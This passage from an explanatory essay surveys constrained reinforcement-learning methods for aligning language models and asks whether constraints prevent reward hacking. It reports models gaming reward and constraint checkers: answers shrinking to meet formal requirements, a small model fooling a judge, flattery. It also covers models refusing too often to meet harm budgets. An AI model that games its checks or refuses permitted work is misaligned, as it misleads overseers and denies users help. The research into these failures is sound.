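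On HarmBench, every version of RAD clearly beat the reference. Against Safe RLHF, the versions with equal weights and Wang weights, which come from insurance pricing, lost slightly more often than they won. Theversions with power and exponential weights led by about 10 and 8 points. The CVaR version led by under 4 points, less than the variation between runs. The VaR version had the highest share of wins on HarmBench but the lowest share of safe answers on BeaverTails, so the versions rank differently under the cost model and the independent judge.

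The cost model's scores suggest that CVaR weights thinned the high-cost tail. The version trained with them had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower average cost over the worst tenth of answers. By the reward model's scores, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four versions were about as helpful.

RAD and Safe RLHF differ in their training methods as well as their constraints. Safe RLHF trained with a critic, while RAD used a simpler policy-gradient method that compares two answers to each prompt. The version of RAD with equal weights provides a rough check on whether the training method explains RAD's gains, because its constraint is close to Safe RLHF's. It did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains of the other versions probably come from the weight they put on the tail.

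### Training directly on comparisons

Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because the reward can be inferred from the policy that maximises it under a KL penalty. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in reward is β, the weight of the KL penalty, times the difference between the changes in their log-probabilities during training. DPO therefore trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, treating β times each answer's change in log-probability as its reward.

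This doesn't carry over directly to two goals, because people compare answers for helpfulness and for harm, but nobody has compared them on *r* − λ*c*, which the constrained policy maximises. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) solve this by training two language models. The first learns only from the helpfulness comparisons, and then supplies the reward for the second, which learns from the harm comparisons.

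For example, suppose the first model implies that answer A has 2 points more reward than answer B, while the second implies that A scores 1 point lower after a penalty for harm. The 3-point difference between the models must equal λ times the difference in cost between the answers. If λ = 1.5, A's cost is 2 points higher than B's, which predicts that 88% of raters would call A the more harmful answer. Training adjusts the second model until such predictions match the raters' choices, and the algorithm repeats this training as it updates λ.

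Du and colleagues prove bounds on both the lost reward and the violation of the mean-cost constraint. In their tests, the method clearly outperformed SafeDPO, an algorithm by Kim and colleagues (2025) that trains only one model. SafeDPO swaps the order of a pair when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs ordinary DPO. Du and colleagues' method also beat SACPO, an earlier algorithm that needs the right multiplier in advance, but only matched P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO.

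### Applying the constraint when the model answers

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and select among its answers. In Best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* answers to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use *r* − λ*c* as the score and calculate λ from a small set of prompts. Their method, LARA, minimises

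$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big]+\lambda d,$$

where *d* is the budget for the mean cost. The slope of *g* is the budget minus the mean cost of the best policy for that λ. Since this mean cost never rises as λ increases, a binary search finds the value at which it equals the budget. The calculation needs only sampled answers from the unchanged model, so a developer can change the budget without retraining.

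The formula assumes a policy that chooses answers at random but favours higher scores, whereas Best-of-*N* always takes the highest. If two sampled answers score 1.0 and 0.9 and β is 0.1, the assumed policy chooses the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other. The calculated multiplier is therefore approximate for Best-of-*N*, but in tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B it was close to the value at which Best-of-*N* began to meet the budget.

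Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with trained models on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails. For Llama, the calculated multiplier λ was 0.6. Best-of-*N* often chose harmful answers with λ = 0, and with λ = 2 it was less helpful but only slightly safer. With λ = 0.6, it was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to separately trained reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods that apply the score to each word fragment as the model writes did badly and were less helpful than the unaligned model.

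When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, however, changing λ had almost no effect on either rating. The paper's explanation is that the judge doesn't separate the two qualities. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the ratings could also be flat because the cost model measures differences in harm that another judge wouldn't recognise. Human ratings could show which explanation is right.

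### Constraints inside GRPO

Safe RLHF was built on PPO, but many developers now use GRPO, whose normalisation interferes with the multiplier. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem and propose a remedy in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They assign an answer a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the budget is the permitted rate of violations.

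The obvious approach is to calculate *r* − λ*c* for each answer and let GRPO normalise the result. Suppose the reward *r* and the cost *c* are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, the combined score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so after normalisation the reward and the cost each have a weight of 0.71. If violations push λ up to 3, the standard deviation becomes 3.16. The weight on cost rises only to 0.95, while the weight on reward falls to 0.32. A second constraint would also lose weight, even if the model had just begun to violate it.

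The remedy is the one from *MO-GRPO*, which is to normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. A multiplier of 3 then gives the cost three times its original weight and leaves the other weights alone. (Girgis and colleagues also rescale the weights on reward and costs to sum to 1, so some competition remains.)

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the objective. For a rule that 1% of answers break, normalisation multiplies the weight by about 10. A developer worried about rare harm may welcome this, but λ is no longer the amount of reward subtracted for each violation. Normalisation also can't help when a group contains no violations, because such a group gives the model no information about the constraint, however high the multiplier is. With groups of eight answers and a violation rate of 1%, this is true of 92% of groups.

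Girgis and colleagues tested the method in a grid world, in simulated driving and on mathematics problems. In the grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting both its steps onto lava and its time with a low battery to a rate of 1%. They report that normalising first made training more stable and kept the agents closer to their limits in all three settings, without reducing performance on the main task. None of these tasks involved harmful conversation, where the cost would come from a learned judgement that is much less reliable.

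*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the same algorithm to language model agents that choose clinical actions for patients. Before the agent chooses, the method also removes any action that the environment doesn't allow, so the multipliers are needed only for harms that depend on judgement.

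## Whether constraints prevent reward hacking

The parcel robot's operator valued punctuality, *x*, and energy, *y*, equally, but the robot trained on the proxy *x* + 3*y* and gave up three points of punctuality for two points of energy. Suppose the programmer instead has it maximise its energy score while keeping mean punctuality at 4 or higher. This rules out slow driving, which has a punctuality of 1, and the best remaining policy is the brisk driving that the operator wanted.

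The general claim is that constraints stop an agent from gaming one objective against another, because no gain in reward can make up for breaking a limit. The claim rests on five premises:

- The cost measures the harm.
- The budget is right.
- The estimated cost is accurate for the policy that training selects.
- The optimiser reaches a good policy within the limits.
- Maximising the reward within those limits does no harm.

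### Limits on the rewards themselves

In an early test of the claim, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) limited the rewards as well as the distance from the reference policy (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*). They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two automatic scores as rewards. METEOR compares the wording with the line a person wrote, and the intent score checks whether the line has the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of wording and variety in place of human ratings of quality.

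Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They define a reward's proxy point as its value when quality peaks.

The proxy points of two rewards depend on each other, because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose quality is 10 − (*x* − 4)² − (*y* − 4)², where *x* and *y* are the two rewards, and training on either one raises the other half as fast. If the model trains on *x* alone, quality peaks at *x* = 4.8 and *y* = 2.4, and if it trains on *y* alone, these values are swapped. Holding both rewards at 4.8 gives a quality of 8.7, but holding both at 4 gives 10. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and found its highest point. This point differed from the two separate proxy points, and using it in training gave better results.

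They compared five methods. PPO and All-PPO also limited the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Method | Goal | Requirement for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum | None |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the proxy points | None |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum | At most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | At least its proxy point |
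| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Exactly its proxy point |

In ξ-PPO, each reward *i* has a multiplier ξ<sub>i</sub> that rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls while it is above. The policy update uses the combined advantage

$$A=\Big(N-\sum_i\tanh\xi_i\Big)A_0+\sum_i\tanh(\xi_i)\,A_i,$$

where *N* is the number of rewards, *A<sub>i</sub>* the advantage for reward *i*, and *A*₀ the advantage for staying close to the reference policy. The function tanh keeps each weight between −1 and 1. With multipliers of 0.5 and −0.5, the two rewards have weights of 0.46 and −0.46, so training raises the first reward and lowers the second.

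μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest quality, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO let the intent score drift above its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO comes closest to the general claim, because it maximises a sum of rewards within limits, but it did worse than both. Moskovitz and colleagues think its training was less stable.

The comparison used ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's fixed weights and another ten to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO also remained more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. But both successful methods changed the objective as well as adding constraints, so some of the improvement may come from rewarding closeness to the reference policy.

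The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it used one old model, one dataset and no human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, so it doesn't test how the method handles correlated rewards.

### Harm that the cost does not record

A constraint makes the agent lower the measured cost in whatever way loses the least reward. Suppose the parcel robot detects collisions with a sensor in its bumper and has to lower its measured cost by 10 to meet the budget. It could do this by driving more slowly, which would lose 1 point of reward, or by sounding a horn that startles people into the road, which would lose 0.2 points. The robot therefore sounds the horn, and the measured cost leaves out the people who fall because they never touch the bumper.

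A weighted sum can lead to the same behaviour, but the pressure to reduce the measured cost differs. Under a budget, that pressure ends once the cost is low enough, so the robot startles no more people than it needs to. If startling people is the only way to meet the budget, however, the multiplier keeps rising until the robot does it. With a fixed weight, the reward for each unit of reduction in measured cost stays the same.

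An experiment in *LIFT* (2026) shows how a language model can satisfy a constraint checker without doing the task. In one training run, a program gave an answer a reward of 1 if it met every formal requirement in the prompt, such as nested quotation marks, and 1/256 otherwise. The program did not check whether the answer addressed the question. Over 390 training steps, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. With the paper's own training method, the median stayed above 380 words, and no answer under 30 words scored that high.

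In this run the requirements were the whole reward. A CMDP would also have rewarded useful answers, which would have discouraged the collapse. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to meet formal requirements with almost no content. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to shape a reward gives the model something new to exploit. This also applies to an added cost if a program or a network has to measure it.

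### A budget spent in full

If a higher cost brings more reward, the best policy within the budget uses the whole budget. With the three delivery routes and a budget of 10, the robot takes the fast route on half of its trips. Suppose the company considers a mean cost of 10 acceptable but sets the budget at 15 to avoid false alarms. The robot then takes the fast route on 75% of trips, which raises its mean cost to 15 and uses up the company's intended margin for error.

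The simulated runners that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained also used up their cost budgets before slowing down. This is the correct solution to the problem as stated. It is harmful only if the designer would have preferred a lower cost, a preference that a budget can't express.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested how much errors in the thresholds matter. With thresholds 10% below the proxy points, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With thresholds 10% above them, the goal of staying close to the reference policy had little effect on the model, and the rewards rose past the point where they were useful, which also lowered quality.

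Averaging also lets the agent offset violations in some cases with extra safety in others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation", where very safe answers offset harmful ones. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes a similar effect during training. If the algorithm alternates between two policies whose mean costs are 10 above and 10 below the budget, the total violation is zero, even though half of the episodes use a policy that breaks the limit. Counting only positive violations prevents this cancellation.

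### A policy that looks safe by mistake

Training can select a policy because the algorithm has underestimated that policy's cost. Suppose an algorithm considers 20 policies, all with a true CVaR of 30, and the budget is 25. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the budget, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. An estimator that is right on average can still underestimate the CVaR of the policy that the algorithm chooses.

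A critic makes this worse when the policy learns from its estimates, because the policy moves towards actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic has underestimated. A multiplier based on the same predictions, as in WCSAC, then falls as well. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that this led to substantial underestimates and constraint violations in algorithms that learn from stored data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training. Both papers deal with expected costs, and the error is likely to be larger for a tail estimate, which depends on fewer episodes.

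One remedy is to train the critic to overestimate risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure. An extra term raises the prediction for actions the current policy is likely to take and lowers it for actions already in the stored data. Before each move, the robot samples up to 100 actions, stopping when it finds one with a predicted risk below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

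In five simulated tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, which uses a pessimistic critic, reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. They acknowledge that the agent must fail a few times to learn what failure is. Their theorem bounds the probability of failure after each update, and the bound falls as the critic becomes more pessimistic. But the bound also contains the same kind of term as CPO's bound, and with typical settings that term is far greater than 1, so the theorem doesn't usefully limit the probability of failure.

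Pessimism also makes the agent avoid some safe actions. Wu and colleagues found that their cautious estimates could limit reward, so they added a second step that gradually reduces the uncertainty in the estimates.

The held-out test that Chittepu and colleagues use in HC-RLHF is another remedy, because training does not use the test prompts. Its guarantee applies to only one attempt, but a developer whose model fails may change some settings and try again. If each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing and is tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%.

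### Refusals that satisfy the constraint

A chatbot that refuses every request would satisfy most limits on harm. Only the reward for helpfulness trains it to answer harmless questions. In theory, the optimiser finds the most helpful policy within the limit, but a model that refuses almost everything produces few useful answers to learn from, much like the cautious agent that never explored either path in the maze.

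Chittepu and colleagues warn that models trained to put safety first may refuse too often. Setting a budget below zero on a learned cost scale increases this risk. If zero marks the border between harmful and harmless, a model whose answers are all harmless may still have to lower its mean cost, and refusals or unnecessary warnings may be the easiest way to do so. Dai and colleagues show that this isn't inevitable, since their model became both more helpful and less harmful over three rounds of training.

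A cost model that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones also encourages refusals. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the cost model in Safe RLHF is prone to this mistake, because ranking two harmless answers forces it to give one of them a higher cost. According to the paper, the comparisons also outweigh the labels that mark answers as harmful or harmless, since five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. That count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues describe, which contains two label terms for each comparison and so gives the labels more weight. A simpler reason to expect errors is that Dai and colleagues' raters agreed about safety only 67% of the time.

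A developer can also set a minimum for helpfulness, so that a model that always refuses breaks a constraint too. But there may be no policy that satisfies both limits, or training may fail to find one. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for the kind of multiplier method they use covers only the average over training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap with a method designed to make the final policy converge.

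### A faulty reward inside the limits

Constraints on harm do not change the reward. If the boat in CoastRunners had faced a limit on collisions, it could still have circled in the lagoon, with fewer collisions. Similarly, a chatbot could earn a high reward through flattery without breaking a limit on dangerous advice.

Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the rewards too, but finding the proxy points required repeated measurements of true quality. They also tried a version that adjusts the thresholds during a single run. It saved computation and performed well, though it still needed those measurements and sometimes converged to a local optimum.

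The KL penalty can be applied without measuring quality, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that this penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking. The penalty also restricts useful learning as well as harmful learning.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dispute the need to keep the model near its starting point. They try to steer it towards answers on which the reward is accurate. Suppose a judge model gives full marks to a wrong answer because of its unusual format, and a slight change of format loses those marks. True quality shouldn't change so abruptly, so a sudden change in the score suggests that the score is wrong. Their method therefore maximises

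$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R\big]-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

where *R̃* is the proxy reward, *J* its mean under the current policy, and γ here the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇*J* shows how steeply the mean reward changes as the model's parameters change. To compute the penalty's effect, the algorithm measures the gradient at the current parameters and again after a small shift along it, then divides the difference by the size of the shift.

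They prove that a reward model must be inaccurate if its scores often differ sharply between similar answers. Suppose that, for a fraction *P* of pairs of similar answers, the proxy scores differ by more than 3 points although the true scores differ by at most 1. The reward model's average error on comparisons, measured by the Bradley–Terry loss, must then exceed that of the true reward by at least 0.098*P*. If this happens for one pair in ten, the guaranteed excess is only about 0.01, whereas random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't show that the effect is large.

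In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to fool a larger judge that had the correct answers to school mathematics problems. The gradient grew as the true score collapsed, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. Ackermann and colleagues report that the method also did better than a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and with rule-based rewards for mathematics. Their theory assumes a bell-curve policy over continuous actions, which language models don't have. They also say they haven't shown whether the method avoids wide, flat regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers could create such a region, because small changes to a long answer would barely affect its score.

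Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, constrain the model's parameter updates. They found that the main directions of these updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Their method removes the part of each update that lies outside the directions of a clean reference. In mathematics tasks, this delayed the hacking and preserved more of the model's ability, but the method requires a clean reference.

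If the developer already knows what the hacking looks like, a constraint can target it directly. *IR$^3$* (2026) splits an estimate of the learned reward into a clean part and a part linked to hacking. One of its four remedies sets a ceiling on the hacking part and raises a multiplier while the model exceeds that ceiling. The ceiling doesn't cover hacking that the estimate has missed, so this remedy still depends on accurate measurement.

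### Ensembles and worst cases

An ensemble of reward models can reveal some errors that would go unnoticed with a single model. Suppose five models, trained to measure the same quality, each give an honest answer 4 points. A second answer exploits a fault in one model and scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 4.2 to 4, but the honest answer has the higher minimum, 4 to 3. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each average also puts the honest answer ahead, 4 to 3.6.

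*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. It draws on a set-up by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but don't remove it. An ensemble can't detect a fault that all its members share. If the raters preferred flattery, all five models in the ensemble will probably reward it, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the reward is reliable.

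*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) looks for the language model that performs best under an adversarially chosen reward model. This addresses uncertainty from limited data, but like an ensemble, it can't correct a bias that all the plausible reward models share.

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses the lowest of three pass-or-fail scores, for format, length and diversity, so an answer that fails any of them scores zero. This rules out trades between the three objectives as firmly as constraints on each answer would, but it can also leave the model with little to learn from. If a model passes each test half the time, independently, only one answer in eight passes all three, and about a third of groups of eight answers contain none that do.

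Penalising differences between scores can be a mistake when the scores measure different objectives. One of the seven rules that Williams tested subtracts a multiple of the variance between principles' scores from their mean. Suppose an answer scores 6 for factuality and 5 for conciseness, and the multiple is 0.5. Its total is 5.5 − 0.125 = 5.375. If its factuality improves to 9 and its conciseness stays the same, the total falls to 7 − 2 = 5, although Williams writes that a combined score should be monotonic in each objective. A difference between two models' factuality scores indicates uncertainty, but a high score for factuality and a low one for conciseness may both be correct.

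Ensembles help with errors in measuring one objective, while constraints help prevent unwanted trade-offs between objectives that are already measured well. A developer can combine them, for example by requiring the highest harm estimate from several cost models to stay within a budget. This makes it harder for the language model to exploit a fault in one cost model, but increases the risk of needless refusals.

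### Budgets and weights as statements of preference

Defenders of constraints can accept all these failures and still argue that a budget at least makes the trade-off explicit. Anyone can measure whether a robot's mean cost is 10 or less, but an auditor can't check a weight of 0.15 in the same way, because any level of harm is consistent with it. If the multiplier's final value implies a trade-off between reward and cost that the designer finds absurd, that also suggests the budget is probably wrong.

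Much of this transparency comes from keeping the signals separate, which is also possible with a weighted sum. Williams fitted the weights of his principles to a dataset of human preferences. Only the score for avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight, which means people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A single reward model would have learned this preference without revealing it. With separate scores, a developer can set the weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new feedback.

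One counterargument is that a budget is no easier to choose than a weight. In the study by Moskovitz and colleagues, finding the budgets took as many runs as tuning the weights, and setting them 10% too high or too low lowered quality. Budgets also don't always replace weights, since the formulation in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* needs a budget for each constrained objective and a weight for each of the others.

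A method described in terms of constraints can also be an ordinary weighted sum. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a Lagrangian but keeps the multipliers fixed, and states that it doesn't solve a constrained problem. An auditor should therefore check whether anything in training adjusts when the model exceeds a limit.

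Budgets and weights also express different preferences. In the example of the three delivery routes, a budget still limits the harm when the reward for the fast route rises, so it suits a legal limit or a duty to pedestrians. A weight lets the harm grow with the benefit, so it suits costs that the company bears itself, such as electricity.

The choice of units matters for both. A city council can debate a limit on injuries per million deliveries without knowing how the robot was trained, but it could not sensibly debate a mean cost of −10 on a scale that a neural network has learned.
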